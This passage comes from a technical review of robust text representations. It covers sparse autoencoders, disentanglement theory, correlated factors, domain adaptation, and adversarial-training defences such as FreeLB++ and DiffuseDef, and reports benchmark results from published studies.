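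The typos may have been unusually harmful because they included flipped capitals, which can split even a correctly spelt word into rare tokens. Testing the same model on the same questions with both typo generators would show how much the choice of generator matters.

### Sparse autoencoders as a form of disentangling

SAEs try to disentangle a representation by giving each meaningful factor its own feature. Unlike the method of Wu and colleagues, an SAE usually works on a trained model and leaves it unchanged. It can identify the features that share dimensions, but those features still interfere inside the model. In Llama's case, the 65,536 directions cannot all be at right angles because the space has only 4,096 dimensions.

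The features also need not be statistically independent, because the training objective does not penalise dependence. Suppose "restaurant" and "waiter" are each active in 10 per cent of texts, always at strength 1. If they were independent, both would be active in 1 per cent of texts. If both are active in 8 per cent instead, their mutual information is 0.18 nats, but the average sparsity penalty is the same in both cases.

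The SAE's penalty on total feature strength can discourage it from separating features. If two features at right angles always appear together at strength 1, representing them separately takes a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can represent the pair at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Correlated factors, which are common in text, may therefore end up in one feature.

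Individual SAE features are not very stable either. Suresh and colleagues cite 2025 research in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned different features. Their own score, which combines all the features, gave nearly identical results across such runs. An SAE may therefore reliably detect unusual text even if its individual features are not a reliable list of what the model represents.

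Small perturbations also change which features are active. On MMLU-CF, typos in 75 per cent of words activated about 10 per cent more features in Llama. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which an attacker edits tokens to disrupt the match between the concepts in a text and the SAE's features. The paper assumes that small edits usually change the meaning only slightly. This is reasonable for typos, but inserting "not" is also a small edit, and the features should change when it alters the meaning.

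The changes can at least serve as a warning. When a clean story is compared with one that has typos in 20 per cent of its words, Suresh and colleagues' score is higher for the misspelt story about 82 per cent of the time.

Rewriting a representation as sparse features does not remove an attack from it, at least in images. Stevinson and colleagues took images that a model classified correctly, along with attacked versions of them that it always got wrong. They replaced the activations of one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers they tested, accuracy on the attacked images rose only to 1 or 2 per cent. In the last layer it rose to 11 per cent, but accuracy on the clean images fell to 86 per cent.

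## The view that independence is the wrong aim

Wu and colleagues, Zhao and Mao, and Xu and colleagues penalise dependence between the parts of a representation. Other researchers object that independent parts need not match any real factors, and that parts that do match them cannot be independent if the factors are correlated. Most of the experiments behind this objection use simple images, because researchers know exactly which factors produced them, but the mathematical arguments also apply to text.

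### Why data cannot identify the true factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal which independent representation is the right one. Let z be a vector of two or more independent factors. Infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though changing any one factor in z changes every coordinate of f(z). Data that came from z could equally have come from f(z), through a generating process that first undoes f. A method that sees only the data cannot tell which of the two it came from, so its answer must be wrong in one of the two cases.

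The simplest case is a rotation. Let a and b again be independent, standard normal scores for a film's acting and plot. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u1 = (a + b)/√2, u2 = (a − b)/√2.

Apart from scale, this is the earlier mixture of the two scores, so the new variables are independent and their total correlation (TC) is zero. Each also has variance 1, so together they have the same distribution as a and b. But a film with a = 1 and b = 0 has u1 = u2 = 0.71, and raising only the plot score, b, to 1 changes both variables, with u1 rising to 1.41 and u2 falling to 0.

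This also applies to distributions that, unlike the normal, don't look the same from every angle. If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair and convert back. The new variables are again uniform and independent, but the scores 0.84 and 0.50 have become 0.76 and 0.76.

The methods for text do use labels, but a single label for the whole text may not help. In Wu and colleagues' design, the network adds the logits from all the heads. If the heads are linear, any weighted sum of a and b is also a weighted sum of u1 and u2, so the rotated parts predict sentiment as well as the original ones. DTRL partly avoids this by giving each of its two parts its own label.

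The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that favours the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that a model may naturally converge on the right solution in practice. But this success would depend on whether the assumptions built into the model fit the data, which a low total correlation cannot confirm.

### Twelve thousand models

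To find out how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models. They combined six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starting points. Because they knew the true factors, such as an object's shape and position, they could score how well each model separated them.

The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers could not reliably identify the good runs from total correlation, reconstruction error or other measures that need no labels.

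They also found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of z as the encoder samples it, with noise. But people who use such a model usually take the mean of z, and the total correlation of the means generally rose, except with a method that directly penalises correlation between them. In the earlier example of two noisy copies of x, raising the variance of each noise term from 1 to 9 cuts the total correlation of the samples from 0.14 to 0.005 nats, but the two means remain identical. A text classifier that trains with noise and predicts from the mean, as VIBERT does, could have the same problem if it used a total-correlation penalty.

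Locatello and colleagues then tested the common claim that a disentangled representation lets a later classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably improve this ratio. Accuracy itself rose with most of the scores on some datasets, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation holds, and more information would help a classifier whether or not the factors were separate.

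This is good evidence that disentanglement does not automatically help, but weaker evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models were reliably disentangled. The experiment also did not test small perturbations or domain shift.

### When the factors are correlated

So far the true factors have been independent. Suppose instead that half of a shop's reviews are about books and half are about kettles, and that half of all the reviews are positive. Books account for 80 per cent of the positive reviews, and kettles for 80 per cent of the negative ones. Sentiment and product then share 0.19 nats of information. If one part of z identifies the sentiment and another identifies the product, the two parts must share at least that much. If they are forced to be independent, at least one of them can no longer fully identify its factor.

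The damage can be large. If the sentiment part stays perfect, the product part must predict "book" for the same share q of positive and negative reviews. It is then wrong on at least |q − 0.8| of the positive reviews and |q − 0.2| of the negative ones, which averages at least 0.3. So the product part can be right at most 70 per cent of the time, while ignoring the text and guessing the product from the sentiment would be right 80 per cent of the time.

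When continuous factors are correlated, a penalty on total correlation can favour mixing them. If Gaussian scores for acting and plot have a correlation of 0.5, their total correlation is 0.14 nats, but their sum and difference have a total correlation of zero. Rotating the scores into their sum and difference therefore improves the objective, whereas rotation made no difference to it when the factors were independent.

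Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this for models that generate data from independent codes. In their example, a model with independent codes for body height and foot length would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, so it cannot match the data. Under their assumptions, a model that matches the data must have entangled codes.

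They trained 4,260 models, many of them on images in which they had correlated two factors. In one dataset, which shows coloured objects in a room, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the model's codes, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The score for size and angle was 0.08 with no correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The increases on two other datasets were much smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

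In the strongly correlated models, one code typically tracked the main trend of size and angle changing together, and another tracked departures from it. These codes are much like the sum and difference of the acting and plot scores.

### Independence given the attributes

One response is to permit the dependence that the real factors have and penalise only what is left over. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, give each known attribute its own part of z and require

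I(z1;z2|s1) = 0 and I(z1;z2|s2) = 0,

where s1 and s2 are the attributes. For the shop, this means that the sentiment part and the product part must be independent among positive reviews, among negative reviews, among book reviews and among kettle reviews. Two perfect parts meet this condition, because among positive reviews the sentiment part never varies. A sentiment part that also records the product fails it, because among positive reviews it would still predict the product part.

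They compared three ways to estimate two attributes from noisy measurements. The attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 in the test. The table gives the share of the attributes' variance that each model explained.

| Training aim | Correlated data (per cent) | Uncorrelated data (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Prediction and independent parts | 69.8 | 65.0 |
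| Prediction and conditionally independent parts | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The ordinary model estimated each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one. This reduces the effect of noise while the correlation lasts, and adds error once it disappears. Full independence did worse even on the correlated data, because the model had to subtract nearly half of the other measurement to keep its two estimates uncorrelated. Conditional independence cost one percentage point on the correlated data and gained 3.3 on the uncorrelated data. (These results fit a noise variance of 0.1; the paper prints 0.01.)

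For larger networks, Funke and colleagues train a discriminator on real and shuffled pairs of parts, as DTRL does, but shuffle only among examples that share an attribute. They tested this on photographs of faces, using a training set chosen so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49 per cent of the men who were not smiling. With conditional independence, the failure rate fell to 25 per cent.

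The method needs attribute labels for at least some examples, and the shuffling works only for attributes with distinct categories. A developer also has to know which correlations are likely to change. If book reviews stay more positive than kettle reviews, a classifier that uses that correlation will be slightly more accurate than one that ignores it.

### The same problem between domains

Many methods for domain shift try to make the representation z independent of the domain, so that film and restaurant reviews, for example, have the same distribution of z. The aim is for a classifier that works on one domain to work on the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that if the domains have different shares of positive labels, any classifier that uses such a z must make errors on at least one of them.

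Suppose 50 per cent of film reviews and 80 per cent of restaurant reviews are positive, and z has the same distribution in both domains.

1. The classifier receives only z, so it predicts "positive" for the same share p of reviews in each domain.
2. Half of the film reviews are positive. If the classifier calls a share p positive, it must be wrong on at least |p − 0.5| of them.
3. By the same reasoning, it must be wrong on at least |p − 0.8| of the restaurant reviews.
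4. The distance from p to 0.5 plus the distance from p to 0.8 is never less than the distance between 0.5 and 0.8. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.3.

A classifier that makes no errors on films has p = 0.5, so it must misclassify at least 30 per cent of restaurant reviews. In the Ben-David bound, matching the domains has removed the divergence but raised λ to at least 0.3. If the matching is less exact, so that the shares of positive predictions can differ by 0.1, the two error rates need only add up to 0.2. This is why *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that better alignment increases the joint error when the label distributions differ.

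The remedy named in that paper's title is to match the domains separately for each label. Positive film reviews should have the same distribution of z as positive restaurant reviews, and likewise for negative ones. Suppose the classifier then misclassifies 10 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones in either domain. Its error is 7.5 per cent on films and 9 per cent on restaurants, well below the limit that full matching imposes. This method is harder to apply when the restaurant reviews are unlabelled, because the developer has to estimate which ones are positive.

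This argument counts directly against methods that align two domains, but less against Wu and colleagues' method, which uses no text from the target domain and so never forces the two distributions to match.

Matching within each label is not always right either. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures, each of which calls for a different kind of independence:

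- If the label produces the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words, z should be independent of the domain given the label.
- If the text produces the label, as when a moderator reads a comment and marks it as toxic, the label should be independent of the domain given z.
- If a hidden cause affects the label and also reaches the text by another route, z itself should be independent of the domain.

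Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. If the moderator's judgement depends on the text and the domains differ in how much abuse they contain, making z independent of the domain given the label may remove some of the information the moderator used. Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly a representation that predicts the label violates each condition, and gives most weight to the condition the representation can meet. It needs at least two training domains that differ enough to distinguish the structures. They report that it recovered the correct structure on synthetic data and did better than methods with a fixed condition on coloured digits. However, a single text dataset may mix the structures, as their medical example does.

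### New combinations of factors

Supporters of disentangling often argue that a model that represents factors separately can handle combinations that were not in its training data. A classifier trained on praise for books and complaints about kettles should then correctly classify praise for a kettle.

Träuble and colleagues ran a similar test on their images of objects in a room. They took the model with the best disentanglement score of the 180 trained on the strongest correlation between object size and viewing angle, though even this model had mixed the two factors. They then gave it images with a large object and a small angle, a combination with zero probability in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and its codes for them extended the regular grid formed by its codes for the training images.

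So a model can handle new combinations of two factors without separating them. Mixing the factors need not lose information, since two numbers can be recovered from their sum and difference. But the test was a visual check of how selected models reconstructed simple artificial images, and it did not cover classification. Even if the representation extends well to new combinations, a classifier trained on it might still learn to predict size from the angle and fail on them, much as the ordinary classifier in Funke and colleagues' experiment failed on unsmiling men.

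### Pairs that differ in one factor

The impossibility theorem assumes that the method receives only unlabelled examples, one at a time. Even weak supervision can get around this limit. Suppose a developer has two reviews that express the same opinion of the acting but different opinions of the plot. The reviews differ in only one of the original coordinates, a and b, but in both coordinates after the rotation. A method that requires only one part of z to change can therefore reject the rotated version, without information about which factor changed or what it means.

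Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on image pairs of this kind, without breaking the correlations in the data. These models separated the factors much better than the unsupervised ones, often with a perfect score. A few labels also helped after training. A simple correction using 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15.

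For text, a review and a misspelt copy make such a pair, because only the spelling differs. Small perturbations are therefore an easy way to get the supervision that the theorem requires. Two natural reviews that differ only in their domain are much harder to find, since a restaurant review and a film review rarely make the same points.

### RepLIn

Another way to supply the missing information is to vary a factor deliberately. If a shop asks people to write equal numbers of positive and negative reviews of each product, sentiment and product become independent in those reviews, and penalising dependence there does not conflict with the facts. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built a method called RepLIn on this idea. It has three training terms:

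- the usual prediction error, on all examples
- a penalty on dependence between the parts of z, only on examples where someone has set one factor independently of its causes
- a reward for dependence between each part and the attribute it represents, on all examples

The first experiment used an artificial dataset of points in a plane with two binary attributes, A and B, which always matched in the ordinary data. In the varied data, B was independent of A. When varied examples made up 10 per cent of the training data, RepLIn predicted A correctly for 87.9 per cent of new varied examples. Ordinary training, with the varied examples repeated to balance the two kinds, reached 73.6 per cent, and the best of the six other methods reached 80.4 per cent.

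The gains on real data were much smaller. The image task was to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was linked to gender, and the text task was to detect toxic comments where toxicity was linked to mentions of women. Sreekumar and Boddeti created both the links and the varied examples by choosing which photographs and comments to include. The table compares RepLIn with ordinary training that also repeats the varied examples. All figures are percentages.

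| Data | Varied share of training data | Ordinary training, linked test | RepLIn, linked test | Ordinary training, varied test | RepLIn, varied test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 50 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Images | 5 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Text | 50 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Text | 10 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Text | 1 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

On varied images, RepLIn gained 0.9 to 2.4 points in every setting. On varied text, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.8, with notable gains only when at least 30 per cent of the training data was varied.

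The paper's main measure for these tests is the relative drop in accuracy from the linked test to the varied one, which makes the method look better. On text with a varied share of 50 per cent, RepLIn narrowed the gap between the two tests from 6.8 to 4.0 points, but about 70 per cent of that narrowing came from lower accuracy on the linked test. Sreekumar and Boddeti expect some loss there, because their method removes a clue that helps while the link lasts. But on these figures, RepLIn would raise overall accuracy only if the link were broken in more than about 72 per cent of future comments.

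The experiments do support a connection between dependence and fragility, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across many networks trained on the artificial data. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy had strongly dependent parts, but some networks with dependent parts lost little. Independence therefore seems to be one way to achieve robustness on this task, but not the only way.

### Representation transplants

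Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, propose a method that never tries to separate the factors. They split a prediction into two steps. Abduction infers something unobserved about the source of the text, and deduction predicts the label given the text and that inference:

P(y|x) = Σ P(u|x) × P(y|x,u),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the unobserved variable u.

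In the earlier example of restaurant reviewers who write "A pleasant evening", 90 per cent of paying customers and 40 per cent of guests give a positive rating. Those two rates are the deduction step, and the share of each group among people who write the sentence is the abduction step. If 80 per cent of them are customers, the probability of a positive rating is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If only 20 per cent are customers, it falls to 0.50. The deduction step is the same in both cases, but a classifier trained on the first mix of reviewers will be too confident about the second.

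The training data give only the total. A probability of 0.80 could also come from equal numbers of customers and guests with rates of 100 and 60 per cent. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this ambiguity entanglement and use it to work out which new domains are plausible. Their method takes a fixed representation from a pretrained model and applies a linear change, the transplant, that replaces the abduction part and keeps the deduction part. An adversary searches for the transplant that harms the classifier's performance most, and the classifier is trained to perform as well as possible in that worst case.

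On a set of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses in the new domain, the method scored 76 per cent, while ordinary training and five established alternatives scored around 10 per cent. The method is designed for exactly this kind of shift. On two more realistic image benchmarks, where its assumptions hold only approximately, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe the results as competitive.

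Their method still assumes that people with the same unobserved traits respond to the same text in the same way in every domain. It also assumes that a linear function of the representation can express both steps. If restaurant guests in one city are more generous than guests in another, the deduction step also changes, and the guarantee no longer applies unless u captures that difference.

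## The view that training data and procedure matter more

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim kept a pretrained representation and changed how the classifier learned from it. Other researchers expect most improvement to come from changes to training, and they don't require the representation to take a particular form. In their view, a film-review classifier fails on "wodnerful" because its labeled training data rarely included that spelling, and it fails on restaurant reviews because the data included too few of them. The remedy is to train it on more varied text, on altered copies of its training text (augmentation), or on text altered specifically to cause errors (adversarial training). These methods also change the representation, but the developer doesn't have to specify that its parts should be independent, distant or meaningful.

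### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Augmentation can cover only a tiny share of the possible changes to a text. A review with 20 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has about 95 trillion versions. An alternative is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens. An embedding can change by any small amount, so training can use gradients to find harmful changes instead of trying words one by one.

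Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, developed a version of this that researchers still use. It approximately solves

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the embeddings of a text, δ for the change to them, ε for its maximum size and L for the loss. For each batch of texts, training proceeds as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a small random δ to the embeddings.
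2. **Inner step.** Compute the gradient of the loss and move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to that length.
3. **Stored gradients.** The same computation also shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss at the current δ. Store that gradient, and repeat the inner step until there are K of them.
4. **Outer step.** Average the K stored gradients and update the parameters once.

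Standard adversarial training searches for a perturbation δ with projected gradient descent (PGD) and trains only on the final δ. FreeLB also trains on the intermediate values of δ. This adds almost no computation to PGD training, but FreeLB still needs K passes through the network, while ordinary training needs one.

Suppose the embedding of "wonderful" is (2, 1), and the classifier's margin for "positive" is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which is 2.0. Ignoring the random start, inner steps of length 0.5 move the embedding to (1.7, 0.6) and then to (1.4, 0.2), and the margin falls to 1.5 and then 1.0. With the usual loss, training on the clean embedding alone would increase the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Averaging over all three points increases them in a ratio of about 3.3 to 1, because the perturbation reduces the second number from 1 to 0.2, so the classifier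 learns to rely more on the first.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. The researchers measured robustness only to changes in the embeddings, not to attacks on real text. They argued that an attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than one on text, since it can make changes that no real word would produce. But that is true only if ε is large enough to reach the words an attacker would use.

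### A controlled comparison of text defences

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB's robustness to word attacks depended heavily on ε, the limit on perturbation size. On AG News, raising ε from 0.01, a typical value, to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5 to 45.8 per cent. The same change increased PGD training's accuracy from 21.8 to 45.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from the wider search rather than FreeLB's averaging. Li, Xu and colleagues then removed the limit and used up to 30 inner steps, and called the result FreeLB++.

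They compared it with ten earlier defences under the four limits on attacks described above. They did not let any defence use the attacker's list of synonyms. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack for some of the defences.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
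| Augmentation with attacked text | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK (random masking) | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ beat InfoBERT, which compresses word vectors, by about 20 points or more in three of the four columns. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than BERT's. But against BERT-Attack, it did worse than several other defences on AG News and barely beat SAFER on IMDB. The researchers also developed FreeLB++ themselves, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its competitors.

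The Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, the defence that Wu and colleagues left out of their comparison, was much less effective when it was trained without the attacker's list of synonyms. Under TextFooler on AG News, it scored 44.9 per cent when trained with that list and 28.7 per cent when trained with another, even though the two lists overlapped substantially.

The way a defence combines predictions can also inflate its score. SAFER classifies several altered copies of each text and combines the results. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8 per cent when it averaged the logits for these copies and 78.6 per cent when it took a vote among their predicted labels. Its clean accuracy was the same with both methods. Votes tend to be nearly unanimous, so an attacker often can't tell whether replacing a word has brought the model closer to an error. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging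 logits in tests.

Results from separate studies are hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues found that InfoBERT scored 65.0 per cent under TextFooler on AG News, about twice its score here, while FreeLB scored only 13.6 per cent. Their attacks could change fewer words, but that would not explain why InfoBERT did much better than it did here and FreeLB did much worse. Differences in implementation probably matter as much as the choice between some of these methods. Combining methods may also work better than using one alone, since adding FreeLB to DisIB raised accuracy under TextFooler on all four datasets.

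### Denoising and ensembling in DiffuseDef

A more recent defence builds on adversarial training by cleaning up the representation before the classifier uses it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, whose work appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, start with a classifier trained by a method such as FreeLB++. They freeze it and train one extra layer to predict random noise added to its internal vectors:

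h_t = √(a_t) × h + √(1 − a_t) × e.

Here h is the vector for a clean text, e is random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The layer receives h_t and t and learns to estimate e.

To classify a new text, the model makes ten copies of h, adds slightly different noise to each, removes the estimated noise in five steps, and predicts a label from the average of the copies. The hope is that an attack shifts h somewhat like noise does, so the same layer can undo part of the shift.

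The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler, averaged over five runs. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| InfoBERT | 35.5 | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 84.5 | 82.1 | 66.7 |

DiffuseDef gained 21 to 38 points over FreeLB++ without using a penalty to separate factors, and its clean accuracy was almost unchanged. Adversarial training contributed little to the result. On AG News, removing it lowered accuracy from 84.5 to 80.3 per cent, while removing the ten copies lowered accuracy to 64.2 and removing denoising lowered it to 57.1. These results support the view that procedure matters, but much of the benefit comes from what the model does when it classifies a text.

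Li, Zhou and colleagues say that randomness also helps mislead the attack, as with AdvFooler. On AG News, TextFooler needed about twice as many queries against DiffuseDef as against FreeLB++. DiffuseDef's denoised vectors for clean and attacked texts were only about 15 per cent closer together than FreeLB++'s vectors, which seems a small change for such a large gain in accuracy.

Attacks with access to the model's gradients are harder to withstand. One of them, SemAttack, cut accuracy on IMDB to 3.4 per cent for FreeLB++ and 28.2 per cent for DiffuseDef, removing much of the protection but not all of it. DiffuseDef also needs nearly six times as much computation as BERT to classify a text.

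### Plain training in new domains

The main evidence on domain shift is that methods designed for it have struggled to beat plain training, which minimises the average error on the training examples. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight alternatives on seven image collections. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and each model was trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth. The full experiment involved training 45,900 networks.

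The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For the middle column, the researchers chose each method's settings using images from the training domains. For the last column, they used images from the test domain, which a developer would not normally have.

| Training method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| CORAL: match the features' means and covariances across domains | 67.2 | 69.1 |
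| DANN: match their whole distribution | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN: match their distribution within each label | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM: find features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 66.0 | 69.2 |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. This is evidence against matching domains within each label as a general remedy, although theory favours it over full matching when label proportions differ between domains. Plain training also outperformed earlier published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this improvement came from larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation such as random crops and colour changes.

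Coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes between domains, are an exception to these averages. IRM scored 70.2 per cent and plain training 58.5 when the settings were chosen using data from the test domain. When they were chosen using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 and plain training 52.0. A method that looks for stable features can therefore help with this kind of shift, but data from the training domains alone was not enough to find the settings that worked.

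Later work on the same benchmark has improved both plain training and the alternatives to it by changing the training procedure. *ERM++* (2023) reports that better-tuned plain training beat all recent methods. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that a form of adversarial training did better than plain training on most of the datasets.

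Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for text in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They argued that earlier tests used domains that were too alike, and built BOSS, a harder benchmark with 20 datasets across five tasks. Five established robustness methods helped in some cases but gave no significant overall improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

Their preliminary tests show how much the choice of domains matters. T5, a Google language model, was trained on Amazon reviews and scored 90.9 per cent on new Amazon reviews, 89.3 on Yelp reviews, 75.2 on sentences from film reviews and 49.9 on tweets. It lost only 1.6 points between Amazon and Yelp, a pair Wu and colleagues also used in the other direction, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover. On DynaSent, a set of sentences partly written to fool classifiers, the same model scored 47.4 per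 cent. This is a source drop, measured against the score on Amazon reviews, so some of it may reflect harder sentences rather than the change of domain.

Plain training could still be improved. In most of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy in the new domain rose steadily with accuracy in the old one. But when they trained on MNLI and tested on adversarial inference questions, accuracy on those questions first fell and then rose as MNLI accuracy increased. *SAFT* (2024) reports that updating only a small subset of a model's parameters consistently beat conventional fine-tuning on BOSS's new domains. This may be because the model keeps more of what it learned in pretraining.

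*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes research that found that adding a classifier with random starting weights can distort a model's features during fine-tuning and make it generalise poorly. Studies that instead phrased the task as text for the model to complete found strong generalisation. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

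### Which data a model has seen

Large language models are trained on text from far more domains than BERT was. Yuan and colleagues found that smaller models fine-tuned on plenty of data from a source domain did better in that domain, while large models prompted with worked examples did better in new ones. The large models were LLaMA and two versions of GPT-3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The result fits the idea that broad training data helps, but the large models also differ from the smaller ones in size and training method.

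Detectors of AI-written text allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same model on different data. *TSM-Bench* (2026) did this with mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which generalised much better from one kind of AI text than from another. When trained on English text that language models had produced while doing realistic Wikipedia editing tasks, it averaged 89.7 per cent accuracy across test sets that also included generic AI text. When trained on generic AI text, it never exceeded 73.3 per cent on the editing tasks. The two figures cover different test sets, so the 16-point gap is only a rough measure.

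Training on more sources is not always enough to make a model reliable on a new one. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a RoBERTa model with ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat specialised detectors on familiar domains. When the model was trained on nine domains and tested on a tenth, its accuracy was much lower, whichever domain was left out. It gave a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95 for 99.4 per cent of the texts, so it was confident even when it was wrong. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but accuracy on the benchmark left out was still far below its usual level.

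### Training large models to ignore rephrasing

The same approach can teach a large model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. A common method is a consistency penalty, which measures the divergence between the model's predictions for the original and altered text. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a clean review and 0.6 for a misspelt copy, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats. The penalty is zero whenever the predictions match, even if both are wrong, so training still needs the usual penalty for prediction errors.

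A consistency penalty can be as effective as adversarial training, with less training time. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, tried both a consistency penalty and FreeLB, an adversarial training method, on the smaller of its two models. Each gave a ranking score of 57.53 when combined with the rest of the system. The team used the consistency penalty for its larger model because FreeLB multiplied the training time.

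Training on some perturbations may also protect a model against others, at least modestly. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that trained a model on paraphrased instructions. In tests with typos, word substitutions, random added text and paraphrases in other languages, the method's average accuracy was 2.5 per cent higher than that of continual instruction tuning, which continues training a model to follow instructions.

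*RoParQ* (2025) tested models on paraphrased versions of standard multiple-choice questions. Larger models were usually more consistent, but still not fully consistent. Fine-tuning on paraphrases, with written reasoning, made smaller models as consistent as much larger ones, and sometimes more consistent. If this holds more widely, training on the right variation can substitute for a large increase in model size.

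A model fine-tuned on paraphrases may learn only the style of the program that wrote them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from its own generator and also tested it on paraphrases from other models. It measured robust accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly. The same number of wrong answers therefore lowers the score more when they are spread over more questions. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy, and the paper concludes that adaptation to one generator's style does not explain the gain. The study was small and tested how useful the data were, not a complete training method.

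Prompting is an alternative when a developer can't retrain the model. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites research in which a model was fairly robust to altered instructions when the prompt contained worked examples, but notably sensitive without them. Another approach, which *Flip-Flop Consistency* calls Ask-to-Choose, samples several answers and asks a model to pick the best. This uses more computation per question and cannot help if all the sampled answers are wrong.

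### Unseen attacks and the limits of scale

The main objection is that a model learns to resist the changes in its training data and remains vulnerable to others. Li, Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of adversarial training in general. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FreeLB slightly raised BERT's accuracy on AG News against TextFooler but lowered it from 25.3 to 22.3 per cent against DeepWordBug, which edits characters. Similarly, BERT succeeded on the kinds of sentence added to its training data but failed on some other kinds.

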